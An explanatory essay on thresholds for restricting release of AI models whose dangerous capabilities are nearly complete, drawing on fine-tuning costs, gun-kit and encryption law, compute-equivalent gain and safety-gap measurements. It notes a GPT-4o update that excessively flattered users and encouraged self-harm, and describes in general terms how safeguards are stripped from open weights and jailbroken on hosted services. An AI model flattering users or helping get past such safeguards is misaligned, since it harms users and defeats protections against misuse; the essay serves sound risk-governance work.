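# Thresholds for restricting the release of nearly complete dangerous AI capabilities and model weights

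## Model weights, release and the meaning of a nearly complete capability

Some AI models can help a user do serious harm, for instance by assisting with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. A number of developers have published rules for holding a model back, or protecting it more heavily, once tests show such an ability. These rules are easiest to apply when a model plainly has the ability or is nowhere near it. They are harder to apply to a model that falls slightly short. Such a model cannot do the dangerous thing on the day of release, but a determined user could add what is missing without help, by training the model a bit further or connecting it to the right tools. Whether it should count as dangerous depends a good deal on whether users can get hold of the model itself or can only send it requests.

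### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the result of that calculation, and a modern model has billions of them. To set the weights, the developer runs the model on an enormous quantity of text, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs meet an objective the developer has chosen. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that studied open weights under a 2023 executive order, explains that the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as a large file, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

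Producing that file is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Changing the model afterwards costs far less. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, and it needs fewer examples because the weights already work. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to draft medical notes, or a university might teach it a language that the original training text barely covered. NTIA notes that customising a model typically takes much less technical knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expects the gap to widen.

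People with bad intentions can make the same savings. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards and can also add harmful capabilities. Removing safeguards only exposes abilities that the model already had.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on computers that the developer controls. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the term traditionally means the training code and data are available too, and many "open" AI releases leave those out. The omission matters little for misuse, because the weights alone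 are enough to run and alter the model.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He says some companies control how you deal with the helper, while others let you take it home and do as you like with it.

One advantage of offering a model only as a service is that the developer can see how people use it. Anthropic, which offers its Claude models this way, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News reports that it banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer has no account to ban and would not know about the misuse. The developer can also release filters that screen requests and answers along with the weights,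 but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who runs the model.

Hosting also lets a developer correct mistakes after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

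### From internal use to download

Developers can choose a level of access between fully closed and fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels, including those two extremes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven levels.

The most closed option is for a developer to keep the model for internal use, as Google did with Flamingo. The developer can then give a few vetted partners, such as security firms or academic auditors, access that it can revoke. It can next offer a public service, perhaps a chat application first and an API later. Some developers add a fine-tuning service, which trains the model on users' examples on the developer's machines, so users get a model that behaves differently without ever receiving its weights. In the most open releases, the developer lets people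 download the weights. It can try to limit the download to approved people or open it to everyone, with or without the training code and data.

A staged release moves along this range over time. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms between releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, the release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese developer Z.AI. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

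A developer can cut off access to a model at any stage of release until people download the weights. After that, anyone who has saved a copy can pass it on. Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual users, but this does not remove existing copies. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose design, NTIA observes, prevents any single party from controlling it. A developer that hosts a model can still release the weights later, but it cannot reverse a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes what a developer does before release more important.

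Weights can still spread when only approved people may download them. Solaiman considers such gating a useful but unreliable barrier, since researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this. Weights can also leak by accident. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. Thieves could in principle steal the weights of any hosted model, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed cases as of December 2025.

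The largest models need hardware that few people own, so someone who has the weights may not be able to run them. NTIA suggests that legal takedown requests may therefore be more effective for very large models, whose users tend to rent space in commercial data centres. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The hardware requirement narrows the set of people who can exploit a release, although the release remains irreversible.

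### What a threshold measures

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection or forbids release. Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy sets such thresholds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the policy as requiring stronger evaluations, stronger deployment safeguards and tighter security for a model that crosses one.

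The ability might be giving useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. According to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put enhanced safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out help of that kind. All three acted without proof that their models had the ability.

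*Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but "an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if, for example, people can already get a substitute for one elsewhere. A threshold is also incomplete if "the model can do X" doesn't specify how much work by the user the measurement includes. The same weights can fall below the threshold as shipped but above it after a month's work by a skilled team.

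### Four ways to fall short

Suppose the dangerous ability is breaking into a certain kind of computer system. A tester asks a new model to do it and gets no working attack. At least four situations could explain that result.

A model may have a dangerous capability but refuse to use it. On a hosted service, the user then needs persistence and a prompt that gets past the refusal and the filters. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. The developer has a chance to notice such attempts and suspend the account. Once the weights are downloaded, the developer cannot monitor use, and users can remove trained refusals cheaply, so they need to do little more to use the capability.

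The model may also be able to do the task, but not in the way the tester asked. A model that fails in a single reply may succeed when surounding software lets it run code, read the error messages and try again, or when it gets more computing time per problem. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. It takes engineering skill, time and money to run the model for longer, but no further training of the model. Much of this can also be done with a hosted model, since an API lets outside software use it. Users who lack the skill can rely on tools that others have built. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that access depends on resources and usability as well as on what a developer has released, and that a convenient interface can put both hosted and open-weight models within reach of malicious people who know little about computers.

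In a third situation, the model lacks the ability, but a modest amount of fine-tuning would supply it. The user needs suitable training examples, someone who knows how to train a model, rented or owned hardware, and either the weights or a fine-tuning service that will accept the job. Tse and colleagues describe "skilled developers", who work with a single machine and publicly available fine-tuning tools, and "professional teams", who can retrain a whole model and build software around it. One of these two groups would carry out cheap training jobs.

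OpenAI's researchers tried this kind of further training on gpt-oss before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that performance rose, especially in biology, but on average stayed below that of o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time. In cybersecurity, every model they evaluated remained meaningfully below "High", one of the thresholds in OpenAI's policy. Further training can therefore improve a capability without bringing it to the threshold, and finding out whether it reaches the threshold requires trying the training.

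Finally, the model may lack the ability and need a great deal of training to gain it. The user then needs expertise, proprietary data, money and computing power on the scale of a developer's own team, which Tse and colleagues ascribe to their most powerful class of actor. Someone with those resources might well be able to build a dangerous model from other starting points, so the released weights add less to what they could already do.

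The user who benefits from the work need not be the one who finishes it. Tse and colleagues stress that a capable team can modify an open-weight model and publish the altered copy, which people with no special skill can then download and run. For these later users, the third situation becomes easier than the first. Hosting the model prevents this as long as the weights stay private. It also prevents users from training the model further, unless the developer sells that as a service.

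The four are hard to tell apart. A test that only sends inputs and reads outputs gives a lower bound on what a model might do in the worst case, as Tse and colleagues note. A failed answer looks much the same whether the tester chose a poor prompt or the model lacks the knowledge. Refusals are easier to recognise, but they do not show whether the model could have answered competently.

A release rule has to specify how far along this range a capability still counts as present. If it counts only what a model does as shipped, it will allow the release of open weights whose dangerous ability is blocked only by a refusal that anyone can remove. A rule that counts whatever unlimited money could train into a model will restrict nearly every capable model, including many that are useful and add little danger. Z.AI and Concordia AI set their threshold well along the range, at what a well-resourced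 actor could extract through fine-tuning. The capability is easier to count as present in the first two situations, where it is already in the weights. The dispute is mostly about the third, and about where cheap training ends and expensive training begins.

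## The argument that nearly finished should count as finished

Suppose that cheap fine-tuning would give a model a dangerous ability it lacks on the day of release. A developer that looked only at what the model can do that day would release it. The argument for holding it back has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A certain kind of serious harm requires the finished capability.
2. Finishing the capability is cheap beside the other steps that lead to the harm.
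3. If the developer releases the model, some user will finish it.
4. The developer cannot undo the release.
5. Therefore a rule against releasing the finished capability should apply before anyone has finished it.

The timing matters because a developer can't recall open weights. A rule that applies only once somebody has finished the capability therefore takes effect too late to restrict anything. Tse and colleagues accept something close to this conclusion. They want tests of an open-weight model to trigger restrictions at a lower level of capability than tests of a hosted one, because a developer gives up most of its controls when it publishes weights.

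### Do the premises hold?

The claim that harm requires the finished capability is only roughly true. A model that can find a flaw in a program but cannot write the attack still saves a competent attacker some work, so it may add risk before anyone improves it. The finished capability is also not enough by itself to cause harm. Someone with excellent advice about a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and may fail at any of these.

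Whether finishing is cheap compared with the other steps depends on the attack. If the rest of an attack costs $2 million in equipment and staff, another $1,000 for fine-tuning will stop no attacker who has come that far, but another $5 million would stop many. In an attack on a computer network, the other steps may take time but little money. Fine-tuning at $1,000 could then be the largest single expense. The premise that finishing is comparatively cheap would be false, but a great many people could still afford it. So the comparison with other steps is a proxy for whether the cost of finishing excludes anyone who could manage the rest.

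Even when millions of people can download the model, it is less certain than it looks that one of them will finish it, because most have no wish to do harm and many of those who do are not very capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and how long they can keep at it. An attacker may need a fair amount of each. If half of would-be attackers had enough of each attribute, and the six were unrelated, only one in 64 would have enough of all six. In practice the attributes surely go together, since a rich organisation can hire skilled people, so the real share would be higher.

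People who aren't attackers could also finish the capability. Tse and colleagues list vulnerability research among the benefits of open weights, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines. A security team that trains a model to find flaws in its own software improves much the same ability that an intruder would want. Tse and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The prediction is therefore more plausible than it would seem from counting only malicious experts.

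Developers cannot take back open weights once they release them, but they can mostly reverse the release of a hosted model, because they can monitor and withdraw it. The argument therefore gives much less reason to restrict a hosted model early, unless theft of the weights is likely.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Somebody could finish the model and do a small amount of harm while millions of others used it well, in which case restricting it might do more harm than good. "Before completion" also covers models anywhere from an afternoon's work to years short of the capability. To choose a point in that range, a developer needs some idea of how the harm changes with the amount of work left.

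### A simple model of the added harm

A formula with four terms is enough to see the main effects:

Added harm = (N × p × H) − B

N is the number of actors (people or groups) able and willing to finish the model, p is the chance that each of them then succeeds in causing harm, and H is the harm from one success. B is the harm the same actors would cause if the developer had not released the model. The formula leaves out anyone who can't or won't finish the model, because the release doesn't change how much harm they do.

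Here are two cases, one in which finishing costs $1,000 and one in which it costs $5 million. Every figure is invented.

| | Finishing costs $1,000 | Finishing costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actors able and willing to pay (N) | 400 | 2 |
| Chance that each succeeds (p) | 1% | 10% |
| Harm from one success (H) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm with the release | $400 million | $20 million |
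| Expected harm without the release (B) | $100 million | $16 million |
| Added harm | $300 million | $4 million |

At $1,000, the 400 actors carry out four successful attacks on average. Without the release, they would have carried out one, because each had a 0.25% chance of succeeding by some other route. At $5 million, only two groups remain. They are more competent than the typical member of the 400, so each has a 10% chance of success, but they have better alternatives and would have had an 8% chance without the release. The release adds 75 times as much harm at $1,000 as at $5 million.

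Most of the difference comes from N, which nobody knows. N may not fall smoothly as the cost rises. If most would-be attackers could raise about $10,000, increasing the cost from $1,000 to $9,000 would exclude few of them, but increasing it further to $11,000 might exclude most.

The severity of the harm also matters. If one success did $100 billion of damage rather than $100 million, the expensive case would add $4 billion, and a $5 million cost would no longer look like much protection. A developer could reasonably use a stricter cutoff for biological weapons than for credit-card fraud.

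B changes over time because substitutes appear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail hosted ones by six months to a year. If some hosted model already has the finished capability, an open-weight model with the same capability may arrive fairly soon whatever this developer does. The release then adds only the harm done before that model arrives. The risk that a release adds beyond existing options is its marginal risk, and estimates of it are often the most disputed part of the calculation.

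### When one group republishes the finished model

The $5 million case assumes that each of the two groups finishes the model and keeps the result to itself, but either could publish it, as Tse and colleagues warn.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of the two groups publishes its finished copy. Everyone else could then download it instead of doing the $5 million of work, so at least the 400 actors of the cheap case could use the capability, and the added harm would rise to about $300 million. A 10% chance of that adds $30 million in expected harm, far more than the $4 million the two groups add by themselves. Republication would be the larger part of the risk even if its chance were only 2%.

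A developer should therefore estimate the abilities of the most capable actor that is likely to publish its work. The average downloader has neither the money nor the skill for a $5 million project, so a developer who tested only what that person could do would conclude that the model was safe. The relevant actor must be both able to do the work and likely to publish it. A government's intelligence agency could easily find $5 million but would have good reason to keep its work secret, and a hobbyist who wanted to publish could not afford the training. A company that releases improved models to attract customers may meet both conditions. It might have no interest in weapons and still publish a model that is much better at biology than the original.

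Users of republished weights don't have to pay for training, but they still have to pay to run the model, which is expensive for the largest models. Still, a user who only wants answers for a few days may be able to rent the hardware.

The publisher may also have had other starting points. If it could have finished a rival open-weight model for $6 million, this release saved it $1 million, which may not have affected its decision. The republishing argument is strongest when a release makes finishing affordable for someone who publishes the result and could not have afforded to finish a model before.

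### Unfinished guns

US gun law has dealt with nearly complete products for decades. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearm makers and dealers to hold licences, check buyers' backgrounds, keep records of sales and mark each gun with a serial number. Its definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, as well as the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

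Companies later began selling kits of parts that buyers could finish at home, and some argued that a kit was not a firearm. Police sent the federal government about 1,600 of the resulting untraceable "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule that applied the Act to kits and partly finished frames.

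ATF had to define "readily". Small Arms Review quotes the definition from the proposed rule, which covered a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy". The factors included the time, difficulty, knowledge and tools involved, whether the buyer needs more parts and can easily get them, and how much the work costs. No single factor controlled the result. These factors would describe fairly well what it takes to finish an AI model if computing power replaced the tools and training data replaced the parts.

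The manufacturers sued, and in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Act covers some kits and some unfinished frames. The Court's main example was the "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

The majority compared the kit with a starter gun, which the Act counts as a weapon. A starter gun fires blanks at sporting events, and a person with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour. Finishing the kit took no more time, skill or equipment than converting a starter gun, so the kit qualified too. This is a useful way to set a threshold for something unfinished, because the justices could compare the kit with a case that Congress had already settled instead of deciding in the abstract how much work was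 too much.

The Court deliberately did not say where the category ends. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. He observed that a person might call a box from IKEA a table before assembling it, but few would call a pile of unfinished logs a table. ATF's rule had excluded raw material such as an unformed block of metal. The ruling left cases between that block and the 21-minute kit to be decided later.

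That is a practical problem for sellers, who can face fines and prison. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, conceded that the line was "not entirely clear." He relied partly on the fact that several penalties apply only to people who knowingly break the law. Justice Sotomayor answered that a manufacturer in doubt can submit its product to ATF for a decision before selling it.

In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, sided with the critics, holding that the rule violated the constitutional right to bear arms and was too vague. He objected that the status of a piece of metal or plastic was "left to the subjective determination of the ATF" (Clements, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions*). His ruling does not contradict the Supreme Court's earlier decision, which concerned ATF's authority under the Act and left the constitutional questions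 open (Daily Record, 2026, *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules*).

According to The Daily Record, O'Connor's order blocks enforcement against Defense Distributed, which makes some of the products, and against members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, in connection with some of the company's products. The rule still applies to other people. When ATF issued the rule, it argued that "readily" was not too vague because the older law on machine guns also uses the word and courts have repeatedly upheld it there. So US courts have not agreed on whether a list of factors gives people fair notice, even when the rule covers physical objects.

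Justice Thomas's dissent in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* includes photographs of two equally unfinished receivers. ATF counted one as a firearm because the seller supplied it with drill bits and a jig, which guides the drilling. Thomas thought it absurd that separate objects could change what a piece of metal is, and the majority declined to rule on the point. But ATF's approach makes sense if the question is how much work remains. There is a close parallel in AI, where the same weights are closer to a dangerous capability when someone has published the right training data. An awkward consequence is that a model can move closer to that capability after its release because of something a stranger uploads.

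Gun kits and general AI models differ importantly in purpose. A kit exists to become a gun, and the majority relied heavily on that obvious purpose, even citing the product's name. The Act covers only instruments of combat, so it excludes an industrial tool that fires a projectile with an explosive charge. A general AI model is much more like that tool, since people use it to write software and summarise documents, and its developer may have no dangerous use in mind. Of the two ideas in the gun law, design and ready conversion, only ready conversion carries over to AI models.

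The other difference is that a finished model can easily be copied. A buyer who finishes a gun kit has one pistol, so it makes sense for ATF to ask what an ordinary buyer can do in an hour. Someone who finishes a model can supply everyone, so a test based on the ordinary user would miss most of the danger. Gun law also leaves kits on sale, subject to licences and background checks, whereas anyone who downloads open weights can pass them on without a check. Counting a nearly finished model as finished may therefore mean withholding its weights entirely, which is a much heavier restriction than gun kits face.

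Gun-rights supporters have also compared AI to guns, but drew the opposite lesson. Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* accepts that AI is dangerous and argues that dangerous technology should be in many hands, because the good that comes from wide access will solve the bad. This argument applies to finished capabilities as well as unfinished ones, so anyone persuaded by it has no need to ask how much work is left.

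### Software with a place for encryption

US export rules contain a software precedent. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and the US government has long restricted the export of strong encryption products. A manufacturer could try to avoid the restriction by shipping a program with no encryption but with a slot where the customer can add it. In the rules, such a slot is an "open cryptographic interface". The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) also accepts the name "crypto-with-a-hole" for these products.

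The interface is open if customers can insert their own encryption without the manufacturer's help. It is closed if the manufacturer uses digital signatures or some other binding mechanism to control what goes into the slot. The rules also control "dormant cryptography", which the same document describes as present in a product but inactive until the manufacturer enables it. A dormant function resembles a dangerous ability that a model has but refuses to use, while the open slot resembles an ability that the model lacks but a user can supply.

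An unfinished product can even face a stricter rule than a finished one. Under the licence table published by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that now administers the controls, a product with an open interface needs a licence for every customer outside a list of favoured countries. Several kinds of finished encryption item, including customised products, need a licence outside those countries only for government customers, except for sales to a few countries under tighter restrictions. A plausible reason is that officials can review the encryption in a finished product but not what a customer will later add to an unfinished one.

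The encryption comparison accounts for copying better than the gun comparison does, because a customer who adds encryption to a program can distribute the result. It accounts less well for the effort needed to finish the product, because officials need only check whether the slot for encryption is open, not whether filling it would take an hour or a year. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train them further, so a literal version of the rule would treat every open-weight model as having an open slot. The manufacturer of an encryption product can close the slot and still sell the product, but developers of open-weight models have no similarly reliable way to prevent further training.

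BIS explains, however, that publicly available encryption items, such as free apps posted online, are generally outside the export regulations. Releasing software to everyone can therefore free it from control, whereas public release of the weights is the main reason given for controlling AI models. The encryption rules show that a government can regulate a missing component before anyone adds it, but they offer little support for restricting a public download.

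### The slippery slope

Critics can object that if partway counts as finished, a regulator could restrict almost any model, because every general model is partway to something dangerous. A model that reads scientific papers and writes code has some of the abilities it would need to help with a weapon, and so did much weaker models several years ago.

The same objection came up at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Thomas's dissent cites a lower-court judge who wrote that people can convert any AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle, into a machine gun with cheap bits of metal, even coat hangers. Thomas argued that if an object already counts as what someone could readily turn it into, millions of AR-15 owners might be holding illegal machine guns. The majority replied that the machine-gun law is a separate statute with different wording. It also noted the government's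 assurance that AR-15 receivers do not qualify as machine-gun receivers.

For AI, the natural reply is that the cost of finishing supplies a stopping point. Bringing a weak old model up to a dangerous level would take most of the work of building a leading model, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and having the old weights would save almost nothing. Very few actors could pay that much, and those few would do nearly as much harm without the release, so the formula gives an added harm close to zero. A model that anyone could finish for $1,000 is a very different case, although both are "partway" to the capability.

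A developer can turn this into a rule by setting a budget in advance. For example, it might decide that a capability counts as finished if five skilled people could complete it in three months with $1 million of computing power. The exact figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer could apply them and an outsider could check the result. O'Connor thought no one could do that with "readily". Because a group that completes the capability could republish it, the five people should resemble the most capable group likely to publish.

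The AR-15 shows a limit of this reply. Converting the rifle is apparently cheap, so a rule based on cost alone would have covered it. The wording of a statute protected its owners. A cost limit keeps a rule from covering every product, but the rule can still cover popular and useful ones. If cheap fine-tuning could finish a dangerous capability in every good general model, a rule with a $1 million budget would restrict them all. A developer or government would then have to decide whether the added safety was worth the lost use.

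The stopping point also moves, because computing power gets cheaper and other people publish better tools and data. A capability that costs $5 million to finish on the day of release might cost $50,000 to finish three years later with the same weights. A budget based only on release-day costs will therefore pass some models that it should catch. The developer has to estimate the lowest cost that finishing is likely to reach before people can get an equally useful model elsewhere, since after that the release no longer makes a difference.

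## Measuring how much work is left

A rule that treats a capability as finished when a given team could complete it for $1 million requires an estimate of the cost of completing it. A developer can't get this estimate by inspecting the weights alone. It can look at how much other models have improved after training and what those improvements cost, or try to improve its own model and see how far it gets.

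### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements to a model are hard to compare when they are measured on different tests. Connecting a model to a search engine might raise its score on a history quiz by ten points, while letting it check its own work might raise its score on a maths exam by five. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such improvements into a common unit, the extra computing power a developer would have needed during training to get the same result.

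Suppose a developer uses an amount of computing C to train a model. Someone then improves the model and its score goes up. If C′ is the computing it would take to train an unimproved model to that higher score, then:

Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as training with five times the computing power would have, while a gain of 1 means that it had no effect on the score.

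One of their examples is Toolformer, a fairly small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other tools. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning added about 10¹⁹, or roughly 0.1%. Toolformer then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of maths, factual knowledge and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, about 20.7 times as many as the original model. Because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than just matching it, the gain was more than 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, so the gain there was about 1.

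Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that the compute to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost around $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, which a small company could afford, and 0.01% is $5,000, which many individuals could afford.

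Some improvements need little or no training but make the model more expensive to run. In one, a model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model picks the best. This produced a gain of more than 26, but each answer cost about 200 times as much. That would be unaffordable for a business with millions of customers, but it might matter little to someone who needs only a few good answers.

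These figures include computing but not labour, which can be the larger part of the work. One method for improving mathematical reasoning used about 0.001% of the original computing, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps by hand. At five seconds a step, that is more than 1,100 hours of work. Labelling steps in virology rather than school maths would also require virologists.

The gains are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues worked only from other people's published results, and in a couple of cases, including Toolformer, they had to compare models from different families. When extra training hardly helps with a task, C′ becomes enormous, and so does the ratio. For one combination of improvements on a hard maths test, their formula gave a gain of 1,200,000. They considered some of these estimates implausible.

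The measure fails for tasks that a bare language model cannot attempt. A model that can only write text will never break into a computer, however long its developer trains it, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. This is a serious gap, because many of the most worrying abilities in cybersecurity involve running programs and reacting to the results. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* concedes that its own projections contain a lot of guesswork, and recommends studying performance on tests of dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on compute-equivalent gain and an "average task". This advice seems right, because a gain of 20 on factual questions is a poor guide to whether the same $5,000 would finish a particular dangerous capability.

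The 2023 figures also partly describe work that developers now do themselves. One of the largest gains in the survey came from training models to follow instructions, which was already standard practice by then. A user can't get that gain again from a model already trained this way. The relevant measure for a release decision is how much the model as released can still be improved.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

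A large improvement of this sort came in 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. The resulting model works through a problem in many written steps before it replies.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and estimates a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on a set of PhD-level science questions, meaning that getting the same improvement by scaling up the original training would have taken about 9 times the compute. Across several tests and models, the central estimate is around 10, though individual estimates for Anthropic's models range from 1 to 100. The extra training for reasoning probably took less than 20% of the compute used to train the original model.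 Epoch AI stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which older model each newer one was built from.

About half of the gain seems to come from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Anyone who has a model of this type can let it think longer and pay for the extra output, which for one Claude model was 10 to 20 times the usual amount. But if the training took 10% of the computing behind a $50 million model, it would cost $5 million, far more than the fine-tuning jobs in the 2023 survey. A hobbyist could not pay for that, but cheaper training aimed at one skill might be enough to finish one capability.

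The gain is also uneven. Maths improved a great deal, but roughly a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement, and writing fiction and guessing where someone took a photograph were among the weakest. One likely reason is that a computer can check a maths answer, which gives the training procedure a clear signal. By the same reasoning, a user could probably do more with reinforcement learning for computer attacks than for laboratory biology, because a program can check within seconds whether an attack on a practice system worked, while testing a protocol for growing a virus requires a laboratory and may take weeks.

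*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) measures how much an imagined attacker with a limited computing budget could improve the hacking performance of an agent, a model connected to software that lets it take actions. The attacker can spend the budget on adapting the agent beforehand or on running it for longer. The test consists of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Small budgets improved the agent substantially, particularly on exercises that an attacker could restart after a failure. Attackers often can't restart on a real company's network, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

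*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots success on attack exercises against the money spent on each one and finds that success climbs steadily with spending. On defensive investigations, where the model searches records for signs of an intrusion, the strongest models got close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. A curve of success against spending is close to what a release rule needs, because it shows how much capability each extra dollar buys, but it would have to include the cost of further training as well as the cost of running the model.

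### The safety gap

A model's safeguards may also hide a dangerous ability. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compare a model's capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests with and without its safeguards. They call the difference the safety gap.

Dombrowski and colleagues scored each model by multiplying its knowledge by its willingness to comply with dangerous requests. They measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are related to weapons and attacks but mostly harmless in themselves. To measure willingness, they had another language model generate 1,111 openly dangerous requests and recorded how often each tested model complied. A model that knows 80% of the answers and complies with half of the requests scores 0.8 × 0.5 =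 0.4. Having experts grade answers to realistic dangerous questions would be more direct, but the researchers knew of no such question set, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

The tests covered five sizes of Meta's Llama-3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the biology tests on Llama-3, knowledge scores rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. The models as released typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without safeguards, they complied with up to 95%, and their knowledge scores were about the same.

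The gap between a model's scores with and without safeguards therefore widens with model size. If the smallest and largest Llama-3 models both complied with 90% of requests once their safeguards were removed, the smallest would score about 0.50 and the largest about 0.77. As released, both scored below 0.05. A developer that tested only the released versions would have concluded that a model with 405 billion weights was about as harmless as one with 1 billion. Qwen-2.5 showed the same pattern, but the evidence covers only two model families.

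Dombrowski and colleagues found that users can remove the refusals trained into downloadable models at low cost, and Bengio and colleagues describe the available protections as immature. The score without safeguards is therefore the more realistic starting point for these models.

The growth in scores with model size is more convincing than any single score, which is a less reliable measure of the absolute level of danger. A model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% of the knowledge questions right, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing would still score 0.25. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than guiding someone through an experiment. Some of the altered models did 10 to 30 percentage points worse on harmless open-ended questions, a decline that did not show up in the multiple-choice results.

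The safety gap also measures only part of the distance to a finished capability. It covers what the weights already contain, but not what a user could add with new training data or better tools. If a developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the gap might be small because the safeguards would have little knowledge to hide, but a user might still be able to train the model on that material. To estimate the worst case, a developer would have to remove the safeguards and then keep improving the model.

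### Who could do the remaining work

Any estimate of the work left must assume who will do it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of actor by their resources. The last column of the table shows what each level's resources would plausibly allow.

| Actor | Resources | What they could finish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software and bypass tools that other people have published; they do not change the weights | A capability that the model already has but refuses to use |
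| Skilled developers | One machine and public fine-tuning tools | A capability that needs a modest amount of training on data they can get |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can retrain a whole model and build agents around it | A capability that needs extensive training or a purpose-built system |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's own | A capability that the model largely lacks |

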